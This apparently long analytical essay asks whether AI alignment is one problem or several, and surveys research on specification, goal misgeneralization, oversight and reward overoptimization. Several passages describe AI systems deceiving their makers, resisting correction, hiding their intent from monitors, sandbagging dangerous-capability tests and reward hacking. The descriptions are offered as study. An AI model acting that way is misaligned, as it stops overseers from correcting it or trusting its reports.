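# Is AI alignment one problem or many unrelated ones?

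## What "alignment" covers and what the claim says

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Researchers use the term for at least six tasks: stating the right aim for a system, getting the system to adopt that aim, keeping its behaviour steady in unusual conditions, making it honest, enabling people to check its work, and preventing harm when many systems interact. Some writers think these are separate problems that share a label. Others think a single difficulty underlies them all, and that solving it would solve alignment as a whole.

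If the problems are unrelated, a plan to solve alignment by a certain date, such as OpenAI's 2023 goal of doing so in four years, sets one deadline for six projects that may finish years apart. Estimates of difficulty would also change, because solving alignment would require six separate successes instead of one breakthrough.

### How the word spread

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind AI alignment to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum discussion of the term's history, traces the name to a November 2014 essay in which Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote of "the value alignment problem". Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence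 with Human Interests*, then set out a research programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from machines smarter than people. They called such a machine "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

Even this early use covered several problems. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. MIRI seems to have chosen the name with this breadth in mind. In the thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from MIRI recalls that the institute left "value" out of the phrase so that people wouldn't mistake learning human values for the whole problem. That is one person's recollection, and another participant reports that Russell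 denies having coined the name.

By 2016, writers commonly used the singular "problem" for alignment. Yudkowsky (2016) spoke of one problem in his Stanford lecture *The AI Alignment Problem*, although his notes have a heading for its "subproblems". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) split the work into two obstacles in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, choosing the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong, and then into eight research topics. They conceded that the line between the two obstacles can blur.

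All of this concerned future systems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the word "alignment" to chatbots in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT. They wrote that language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text "are not aligned with their users". Contractors from a team of 40 wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second would rate highly. The share of answers with made-up information fell from 41% to 21% on tasks where an answer had to stay within a given text, and toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful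 language, but the new model did not do significantly better than the old one on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues also said that the model now followed mostly the wishes of the contractors and the researchers, not "human values" at large.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to call systems misaligned because of their effects on society. A recommender system may maximise clicks exactly as its designers intended and still feed addiction or polarisation. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts current uses of the word into three ideals: that a system does its tasks reliably, does not worsen bad social trends, and does not take control from people. The singular is still in use, as in a recent MIRI statement, quoted by Großmann, that calls for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem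 has been solved".

### The six problems

*Value specification*, also called outer alignment, is the task of stating what an AI system should aim at, in a reward, a rule or a text. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for speed will knock over a vase in its way. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) repeats this example from a well-known list of safety problems by Amodei and colleagues (2016).

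*Inner alignment* is the task of getting a trained system to adopt the specified aim and not another one that fits the training data equally well. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable in which the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training labels were all correct, but the photographers had happened to catch the Soviet tanks in good weather, so the network learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

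*Robustness* means keeping the intended behaviour under unusual inputs, pressure or attack. A shop's chatbot lacks robustness if it normally follows the refund policy but grants a forbidden refund when a customer claims to be the manager.

*Honesty* means that a system does not assert what it represents as false. A travel assistant is dishonest if its records show that a train is cancelled but it tells the passenger the train will run, because passengers give better ratings for good news. If the assistant had only an old timetable, the same answer would be inaccurate but not dishonest. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. When Ouyang and colleagues report gains in truthfulness, they are measuring accuracy, because they count true and false answers.

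*Oversight* is people's ability to judge and correct what a system does, including work they could not do themselves. It fails, for example, when a shop owner who cannot read code accepts an AI-written payment program because the demonstration went well, and discovers the flaw only after the money is gone.

*Multi-agent conflict* is harm that arises when several systems interact, even if each does what its principal wants (the person or organization it acts for). For example, if every driver's navigation app picks the same side street as the fastest way home, the street jams.

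The count of six is not definitive. Amodei and colleagues list five problems. One of them, the danger that a learning robot tries something catastrophic, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, does not clearly fit any of the six, and their list has no obvious place for honesty or multi-agent conflict. I don't think social harm needs a seventh entry, because most disputes about it are about whose aims should go into the specification, and the rest resemble the jammed street.

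The borders are not sharp either. Taylor and colleagues point out that Amodei and colleagues treat nearly the same problem as the one in the tank parable as a robustness problem. A network that has learned what tanks look like can still fail on a blurred photograph, and that is only a robustness failure. The network in the parable fails on a cloudy day because it learned to detect brightness instead of tanks, so its inner alignment failure shows up as a robustness failure.

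### How much "unrelated" has to mean

People who say alignment is many problems may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The mildest is *difference*, meaning that the problems are conceptually distinct, so one can describe a system for which one problem is solved and another is not. LaCroix (2026) argues for something close to this in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He treats alignment as a class of problems that vary along three orthogonal axes: the system's objectives, the information people have about it, and the range of people whose interests count. By "orthogonal" he means that less misalignment on one axis "does not guarantee" less on the others, and he claims analytical separability, not empirical independence. Großmann's main thesis has the same form: success at one level does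 not guarantee success at the next.

Saying that solving one problem "does not guarantee" solving another is a weak claim, because the two problems can still be related. For example, passing the written part of a driving test does not guarantee passing the road part, but studying the rules helps with both.

*Independence* is a stronger claim than difference. It means that progress on one problem does not help with another. P(B) is the chance that people solve problem B, and P(B | A) is that chance once they have solved problem A. Difference requires only that P(B | A) is less than 1, while independence requires that it equals P(B). If P(B) is 0.3 and P(B | A) is 0.9, the problems are different, but solving A still triples the chance of solving B. P(B | A) has to stand for the chance of B after somebody brings A about, because solutions to A and B can be correlated even if neither contributes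 to the other. This would happen if careful laboratories tend to solve both problems and careless ones neither.

*Competition* is the claim that progress on one problem can harm another, so that P(B | A) is lower than P(B). Jha and colleagues make this claim about their three ideals. They point out that an object can be both red and square, but it can't be both red all over and green all over. Their main example is the effort to stop chatbots from making things up. This makes systems more reliable but also more competent, which may worry a researcher who fears that competent systems will take control.

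For the claim to bear on deadlines, "unrelated" has to mean that solving one problem does not also solve another. It is not enough for the problems to be different. This definition covers both independent problems and competing ones, although competing problems are, strictly speaking, related, as two claimants on one budget are.

The answer may differ from one pair of problems to another. Six problems make fifteen pairs, and since progress on one problem may help with another but not the reverse, there are thirty questions to ask. For example, better oversight might well help people notice a bad specification, while a better specification does little to expand what people can check.

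Problems can also make each other more harmful without being any easier to solve together. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, explains that a badly specified reward becomes dangerous when oversight is too weak to catch it, and more so when the system is good at finding exploits. Stronger oversight would then prevent the harm without fixing the reward. This is a reason to work on both problems, but they could still be independent.

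The word "alignment" doesn't settle the question either, because a word's related meanings can refer to unrelated problems. The mouth of a river and the mouth of a patient are related in meaning, but problems with one are unrelated to problems with the other. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) distinguish words with several related meanings from words whose meanings merely share a spelling, such as "ball" for a toy and for a dance. They put "alignment" in the first group because the public hears a promise of moral harmony between machines and people, while engineers measure something much narrower.

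### One core, and how to recognise it

On the rival view, the six problems are symptoms of one problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) states a version of this view, defining the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that stands in for it during learning. It proposes reducing alignment to generalization, meaning how far success on what a system trained on carries over to what people care about. Much of the list fits this description. A reward for speed is a proxy for a clean and undamaged room, brightness for the make of a tank, and a rater's approval for the truth. The jammed street fits badly, since each app served its driver's true objective. The proposal also uses a family of proxies, each with its own data, measure of error and threshold for acceptable error. Alignment then involves the same kind of question for each proxy, but it remains open whether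 answering it for one helps with the next.

Scurvy is a clear case of one problem with many symptoms. Sailors who had it suffered bleeding gums, wounds that reopened, and exhaustion. A lack of vitamin C caused all of these, citrus fruit cured them all, and a doctor today can detect the condition with a single blood test. A shared cause, a shared remedy and a shared test could likewise show that two alignment problems are one. But problems can share one of these and not another. Aspirin eases a headache and a sprained ankle, which have different causes, and a thermometer can detect fever from influenza and from an infected wound, which need different treatments.

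Soares and Fallenstein suggest a possible shared cause. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with the wrong goal has an incentive to take resources that people are using. People would object, which gives the system an incentive to deceive them and resist correction. If the argument holds, one wrong goal produces failures of both honesty and oversight, and removing it would remove both. Other failures of honesty would remain, since the travel assistant that learned to please its passengers could give them false information about a train without having any ambitious goal.

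When time is short, a shared remedy matters most, because engineers can use it on several problems before anyone knows why it works. An experimenter can look for one by training a model on a single behaviour and measuring others that the training did not target. The remedy has to be specific, because more money and more researchers would help with all six problems without making them one problem.

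A shared test is the weakest of the three marks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) starts from the fact that nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers measure stand-ins: scores on honesty tests, readings from a model's internal states, or the behaviour of models in which they have deliberately planted a flaw. If one such measurement predicted success on several of the six problems, that would be some evidence of a common core. But *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a model that training has selected for giving the answers that earn reward, and such a model would pass any test of its behaviour. Its high scores would all come from its skill at giving testers what they want, and none of the six problems would be solved.

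## Conceptual arguments that alignment is many problems, and that it is one

Writers on both sides have tried, without running experiments, to settle whether alignment is one problem or many. They ask whether the aims that people call alignment are compatible, and whether solving one would count as solving another.

### Six problems under one phrase

In 2024 Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha published *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"*, an essay that Jha and colleagues describe as an informal precursor of their own paper. Grietzer and Jha list six problems, P1 to P6, each of which some people call "the Alignment Problem":

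- P1: stopping AI agents from taking control
- P2: making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people
- P3: getting systems to solve the problems that users or designers give them
- P4: making sure that AI strengthens people's control over their own lives
- P5: getting advanced agents to learn what people value
- P6: securing good long-term outcomes for society

One objection to the phrase "the Alignment Problem" is that people who use it assume that solving one problem would solve the others, usually without saying which one or why. The main example is the "Berkeley Model", named after research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has human values or wants to take over, so teaching agents human values would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future.

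Grietzer and Jha doubt that a complete grasp of human values is either necessary or sufficient for safe behaviour. It may not be necessary, because people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want. It may not be sufficient, because a system can understand what people value without pursuing it. They also point out that the effects of an AI product such as a chatbot depend on the underlying model, its later training, the instructions built into the product, the interface and the habits of its users, so giving the model good values would not determine what the whole product does.

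This is a good argument against the Berkeley Model but a weaker one against using a single name. People speak of "the climate problem" without believing that one measure will fix it. Reducing several problems to one is also sometimes correct. Doctors long thought that consumption, a disease of the lungs, and scrofula, a swelling of the neck glands, were separate diseases, but the same bacterium causes most cases of both.

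The problems on the list are still related. People want an AI's reasoning to be intelligible largely because that would help them catch other failures, including an attempt to take control. Grietzer and Jha themselves call the problems "related but distinct", so they aren't claiming that the problems are independent.

The essay is more convincing on how the shared name obscures a disagreement. Many machine-learning researchers count more reliable instruction-following as progress in alignment, while many people who worry about an AI takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement. They disagree about whether making models more reliable now makes a takeover less likely later, and they can't examine that question while they are arguing over what "alignment" means.

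### Whether the aims compete

Jha and colleagues replace the list with two questions, what people are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with. The answers to both differ across their three ideals.

| Ideal | What people try to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, together with the society around them | A moral standard from outside |
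| Takeover avoidance | The aims of very capable future systems | Aims that don't involve taking control |

The column on what people try to align is easy to overlook. One researcher may test a hiring program on sample applications, while another studies who gets jobs in a city where every large firm uses it. They could agree completely about fairness and still reach different verdicts, because one is evaluating the program by itself and the other is evaluating hiring across the city.

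Jha and colleagues then argue that the ideals conflict because they respond to different dangers. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a chatbot repeats a false rumour from its training data. Others, such as a takeover, would come from a system competently pursuing a bad aim. They therefore worry that reducing hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up, also makes a system more competent, which may help it understand its own situation, including whether people are testing it. It could then hide its aims more effectively or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

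Conflict also arises because good behaviour is easier to check than the absence of bad behaviour. "The system does only what we want" and "the system does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent. In practice, a developer can measure whether a model solves mathematics problems, but nobody can list every way it might go wrong. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made things up more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people. They also cite work on training a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, which can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent.

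The hallucination example depends on how developers reduce hallucination. They could give a model more knowledge, which would make it more capable in general. They could also train it to say "I don't know" more often, which would reduce false statements without teaching it anything new about the world. The model would still have to recognise what it doesn't know, but that takes much less ability than outwitting a tester. So the conflict may be between takeover avoidance and one method of reducing hallucination, and a different method might avoid most of it.

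Jha and colleagues say it is an open research question how often interventions against hallucination also increase the abilities a system would need for scheming. Until someone answers it, competition between these ideals is a plausible hypothesis.

### Whether a trade-off rules out a single aim

Jha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from these conflicts. They say that if an intervention helps with one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unite the two.

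Two goals can trade off against each other and still belong to the same ideal. Blood thinners, for example, prevent strokes but cause bleeding. Suppose that for a certain group of patients, a drug adds two years of healthy life by preventing strokes and takes away half a year by causing bleeds. A doctor will prescribe it, because the patients gain a year and a half overall. The doctor can weigh preventing strokes against preventing bleeds because both matter to the patient's health.

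Jha and colleagues' comparison with red and green doesn't fit their examples, because a chatbot that never makes things up and never tries to take control is conceivable. A single ideal can include both goals as long as some possible system achieves both, even though work on one may endanger the other along the way.

Jha and colleagues count both mathematical skill and freedom from hallucination as parts of a single ideal, task reliability. If o3 and o4-mini improved on one and got worse on the other, the trade-off was within that ideal. Jha and colleagues don't conclude that task reliability is two incompatible ideals, so they shouldn't conclude from a trade-off between task reliability and takeover avoidance that those two are incompatible.

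They consider the objection that people who disagree about alignment merely have different values. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other ideals first must think a takeover is implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This is probably true of many researchers, but it weakens the case for competing ideals, because people with the same goal can disagree about facts. Two doctors who disagree about how often a drug causes bleeding, for example, want the same thing for their patient, and better data could bring them to agree.

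Social judiciousness is different, because people disagree about which social trends are bad. Some critics complain that chatbots reproduce old prejudices, and others that they are "woke". No amount of data will fully reconcile these critics, so there may be no single standard that everyone could accept.

Even if we reject the inference, alignment may still be many problems. Health is arguably a single aim, but a cure for malaria does nothing for a broken leg, and nobody expects health to be solved by a particular date. A common aim lets people compare results on one scale without giving them a common remedy. Jha and colleagues could therefore be wrong about the single ideal and still be right that progress on one ideal often fails to bring progress on another.

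They also answer a more modest objection, that the ideals may conflict occasionally but are complementary in practice. They agree that some projects serve several ideals. For example, removing harmful material from training data may reduce both social harm and the danger of a takeover, with little loss of useful abilities. Tests by outside evaluators may help with all three ideals. But they warn that evaluators can test for the wrong thing, such as a system's ability to copy itself when the real concern is demographic bias. They say that anyone who thinks the ideals are broadly complementary needs to give a positive argument, and that they have found none in the literature.

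The demand is fair, but it applies to them as well. A few examples of conflict don't show that conflict is common, just as a few shared projects don't show that harmony is. An evaluator who tests for the wrong thing wastes time but doesn't make the system's bias any worse. This is competition for a budget, which more money could relieve. More money would not resolve a conflict in which reducing hallucination made a system better at scheming.

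### Alignment as a problem of delegation

LaCroix also argues that alignment is many problems, but he starts from economics. A homeowner who hires a builder has what economists call a principal-agent problem, because the builder may want to finish cheaply and knows more about the work than the homeowner. The homeowner may be unable to judge the builder's skill before hiring, to see the work behind the plaster, or to prove in court that the job was bad. LaCroix finds all three difficulties in AI. Companies adopt models whose workings nobody understands, the models may behave in unobserved ways when conditions change, and some of their work is too complex for people to verify.

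This is why he treats objectives, information and principals as separate axes. A builder with the right instructions can still do bad work that nobody notices. Even one who does exactly what the homeowner wants, in full view, can block the neighbour's light.

However, LaCroix's scheme also groups some problems together. Three of the six tasks, inner alignment, oversight and robustness, fall on his information axis. If they all arise because people can't see enough of what a system is doing, a way of seeing more might help with all three. Economics offers some support for this. LaCroix notes that in the idealised theory, a principal with full information can write a contract that makes the agent act in her interest even though their goals differ. Good oversight would then make up for an agent's bad aims without changing them.

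That result may not carry over to very capable AI systems. A contract works because the builder wants to be paid and can't overpower the courts. But the theory shows that solving one problem can sometimes reduce the need to solve another, even if the two are conceptually separate.

LaCroix also describes how failures on different axes make each other worse. Some police forces predict where crime will occur using programs trained on arrest records, which show where officers have been as much as where crimes have happened. Officers then patrol the places the programs flag and make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents suffer most from the error and have the least power to correct it. A badly chosen objective has made the information worse, and both problems harm people whose interests the system doesn't represent.

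He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its aim is easy to state, and relatively few people have a direct stake in it. If he is right, keeping systems narrow would ease several problems at once, but it would also mean giving up most of what people want from general-purpose AI.

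LaCroix concludes that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake, because alignment is a class of problems rather than a problem, and Großmann likewise denies that it is solvable. But one general method can solve a whole class of problems, as the quadratic formula solves every quadratic equation. LaCroix argues more convincingly that a system can serve one group well and another badly, so nobody can align a widely used system with everyone when their interests conflict. This limits what value specification can achieve, but leaves open whether one method could make systems honest, robust and easy to oversee for a principal whose wishes are clear.

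### One problem by definition

One way to make alignment a single problem is to define it narrowly. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

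Under this definition, an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or build an unaligned system while trying to build an aligned one. Deciding what is actually right is also a separate problem. Christiano's alignment problem centres on something close to inner alignment, although he also includes clarifying what "what H wants" means.

Christiano prefers the narrow definition because he thinks many of the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and "are likely to involve totally different techniques". The second reason is an argument that alignment, in the broad sense, is many problems. He gets a single problem by setting aside the ones he expects to need different techniques.

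Still, solving his narrow problem would make some of the excluded ones easier. An assistant that is trying to help will ask whether H prefers apples or oranges when the choice matters enough to justify the interruption, so it would help people correct a poor specification. It should also be honest with H wherever H wants the truth. It would do much less about the jammed street, because every app there already serves its own driver.

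Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people aren't trying to have as many children as possible, so we can't infer a system's motives just from what its training rewarded. His claim that the core is one problem is therefore a prediction, because he expects "trying" to correspond to something more exact but says this may not become clear until researchers have made significant progress.

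### A central difficulty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue that alignment has a hard part that most research avoids. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists dozens of reasons to expect that the first AI system much smarter than people will kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success: he would accept a system that does something hugely useful with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Most everyday chatbot failures don't matter by that standard.

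The central argument is that training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world, because they make its predictions fail, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour during training as the right goal would. Yudkowsky therefore expects abilities to extend to new situations further than good aims do. His example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People's abilities extended as far as flying to the Moon, but they use contraception to avoid having children.

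Several alignment problems could have a common trigger. Yudkowsky expects that a sharp gain in an AI system's ability would break many safeguards at about the same time. The system might then deceive its makers, resist correction and pursue an aim no one gave it, though it had done none of this before.

But a common trigger doesn't imply a common solution. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence has a simple core, which explains why one kind of mind can do both farming and physics, but he says there is no "simple core of alignment". Experiments can test whether training can still change many good or bad behaviours together. Some of these experiments study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow bad task.

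Yudkowsky even divides the hard part of alignment in two. One approach is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that it never needs correction, but he thinks human values are too complicated to teach on the first attempt. The other is to build a system that has imperfect aims but accepts correction. He thinks this conflicts with the system's general reasoning, since being shut down interferes with almost any goal. He compares training a system to accept correction to training one that has mastered arithmetic to say, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. He warns that mixing up these approaches can confuse people about how hard alignment is, because each fails for different reasons. Grietzer and Jha make a similar complaint about the word "alignment", though their view of the danger is very different from his.

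In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues that aiming a very capable system at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it. He also thinks almost nobody is working on the technical problems he considers most central. In a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he reviews current research proposals and explains why he thinks they neglect what he calls the sharp left turn, the moment when a system's abilities begin to extend very widely but its good behaviour does not.

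If Soares is right, solving the other problems is useful only if the central one is solved too, just as choosing the right port helps a ship's crew only if they can steer. Neither task accomplishes the other, though, and solving the central problem would still leave the work on values to be done. Soares himself expects that success will require clearing a variety of technical, political and moral hurdles. His argument supports working on the hardest problem first, but not the claim that there is only one problem.

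Some also dispute that this difficulty is as central as he thinks. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, includes the opposing argument that good aims generalize further than abilities. It reconciles the two positions partly by considering how much a system acts on its own and how much people supervise it, though its author remains mostly pessimistic. If supervision matters that much, the importance of the supposed core depends on how well people solve oversight.

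### Reducing alignment to generalization

*Alignment via Generalization*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, contains the most exact attempt to find one core problem in alignment. It begins with ordinary machine learning, where a developer chooses a *loss*, a numerical score for errors, and a *distribution*, which determines how often each kind of situation occurs. The developer then trains a model to have a low average loss on a set of examples. Learning theory gives the number of examples needed for a low average loss on that set to imply a low average loss on new examples from the same distribution.

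A model can have a low average loss and still fail disastrously in rare situations. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is dangerous. Model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's in ordinary situations and 10 higher in dangerous ones. A's average loss is then about 0.009 lower, so A looks better, even though it is much more likely to hit someone.

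This is why Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a family of proxies, each a separate requirement with its own threshold, τ. One proxy might measure how closely the car imitates people on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes in dangerous situations. A model meets a requirement if its average loss is no higher than τ. Reducing the loss further gets no extra credit, so smoother driving on a wide road can't make up for crashes.

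Next, they imagine a large population of requirements that together represent what people want. Let L(h) be the average loss of a model h on a requirement drawn at random from that population. The goal is to minimize the probability that L(h) > τ. Developers train the model on some requirements and test it on others it has never seen, which makes alignment a question of generalization.

Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to detect any model that misses more than 5% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1. The developer draws 120 new requirements, tests the model on 35 new examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes every time. By the theory's testing theorem, a model worse than this standard has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. The test takes 4,200 examples in total and works for any model, however complicated.

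Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a model in rounds. In each round, a developer trains the model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, checks it on new examples, and gives more weight to the requirements it fails. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this system meets all the training requirements. The proof concerns average performance over the random choice, so one of the models could still be dangerous.

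The proof assumes that a single model can meet almost every requirement with room to spare. If no model could meet the requirements of both takeover avoidance and task reliability, this assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer hold. The theory therefore can't refute Jha and colleagues' claim that ideals compete, because it assumes that the requirements are compatible.

The reduction also leaves much of the work on the original six problems undone. Choosing the population of requirements is value specification, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to do it. Calculating a loss requires somebody to judge the system's work, so the theory assumes that people have solved oversight for every requirement they include. Counting correct answers wouldn't be enough to measure honesty, because it measures only accuracy. The theory allows a loss to depend on the model itself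 and not just its answers, but someone would still have to invent a way to measure honesty. Inner alignment and robustness fit the reduction much better, because both concern whether behaviour in training carries over to new conditions.

In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means showing how a method for solving B would also solve A. This is most useful when someone already has a method for B. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have shown that several alignment problems can take the same mathematical form, and have provided a shared way to test for success. But they say they have no general theory of when success on some requirements extends to unseen ones. A shared solution would need that theory, or at least a training method that works across requirements in practice.

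Their guarantees also do not cover the case that matters most to whether alignment is one problem. The test assumes that the developer draws requirements at random from the whole population. If that population included honesty, a large sample would almost certainly include some honesty requirements. To find out whether solving the other problems also produces honesty, a researcher would have to leave every honesty requirement out of training and then test for honesty alone, and the theory does not predict the result of that experiment.

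## Cases where one problem is solved and another is not

A more direct way to compare two problems is to look for a system in which one is solved and the other is not. Neurologists call such a case a *dissociation*. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who seemed to understand speech but could barely produce any, and in 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood little. Broca's patient shows that understanding speech doesn't guarantee being able to produce it. His case alone could mean that speaking is simply harder, so that anyone who can speak can also understand, but Wernicke's patients rule out that explanation.

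Two problems can share a cause even if each can occur without the other. For example, a stroke can impair speech, understanding or both, and a drug that prevents strokes protects both abilities. Likewise, a case where one alignment problem is solved and another is not shows that the two are different, but not that they are independent. Establishing such a case also requires evidence that the first problem really was solved, which is often harder to get than evidence that the second was not.

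### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

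The reward was correct on every training level, but reaching the coin and going right earned exactly the same points there, and the agents learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expressed. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a mechanical routine. If the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation, it has misgeneralized its goal.

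The same thing happened in other games. In one, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward. Agents sometimes learned a mixture of goals, though. The CoinRun agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

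One might object that the developers specified the task badly, because their training levels never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. Neither remedy changed the reward, which was already correct for any level. But someone who counts the choice of training levels as part of the specification can still call this a specification failure, so whether the case separates the two problems depends partly on how one defines them.

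*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an automatic way of choosing training levels that reduces goal misgeneralization. A second program searches for levels on which the agent earns much less reward than it could have, and the agent trains on those. The program can find these levels only if the reward is correct. If the reward were for moving right, running past the coin would count as a success. A correct specification therefore makes inner alignment easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee it.

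Language models can make the same mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right option. One version of the training always put the right answer at A, and another shuffled the options. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after the shuffled training. After the training where the answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size did not reliably prevent the failure, since the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

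Some of the models could still do the mathematics. An AI judge found that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, the reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong one. A stricter count, which required the correct number to appear in the reasoning, gave 19%. In at least one response, a model rejected answer A in its reasoning and then chose it. Such a contradiction resembles dishonesty but may not be, because a model that has learned to print the letter A may not be asserting anything by it.

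Mishra and colleagues also asked a question with two options, one harmful and the other honest work. After learning to choose A, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A and never when it was B. A tester who saw only the first arrangement could have concluded that the model had bad values, when it had learned to favor a letter. The result comes from 50 samples of a single question, so it shows that this mistake is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

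A developer can also write a correct reward and get different goals from it, depending on what the system learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a separate target for each stage. After the second stage, agents kept some attraction to features of the first target, even when those features no longer earned any reward. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent finally preferred. These were toy mazes, but developers also train today's language models in several stages.

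### A flawed reward, faithfully pursued

In the opposite case, a system pursues exactly the aim people specified, but that aim is wrong. *Best-of-n sampling* with a flawed reward model is an example. A program samples, say, 100 answers to a question from a model, scores each with a reward model (a program that predicts how people would rate an answer), and returns the answer with the highest score. Training a model on a flawed reward is a less clear example, because the model might earn a high reward while having learned something else, as the CoinRun agents did. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the model, so it can't instil a wrong goal, and inner alignment is solved only in the sense that it has no opportunity to fail.

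*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures the effect of strengthening such optimisation. The researchers used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. They then selected answers by their proxy scores. As the selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell because the selection increasingly favoured answers that the proxy overrated.

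For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score follows the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally give. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The number α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors build up. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, one point above its starting level. At d = 4 the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had selected them.

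Reinforcement learning, which does train the model, produces a similar rise and fall in the gold score. Larger models gave better answers overall but over-optimised the proxy by about as much as smaller ones, so greater ability did not make up for the flawed reward. Penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

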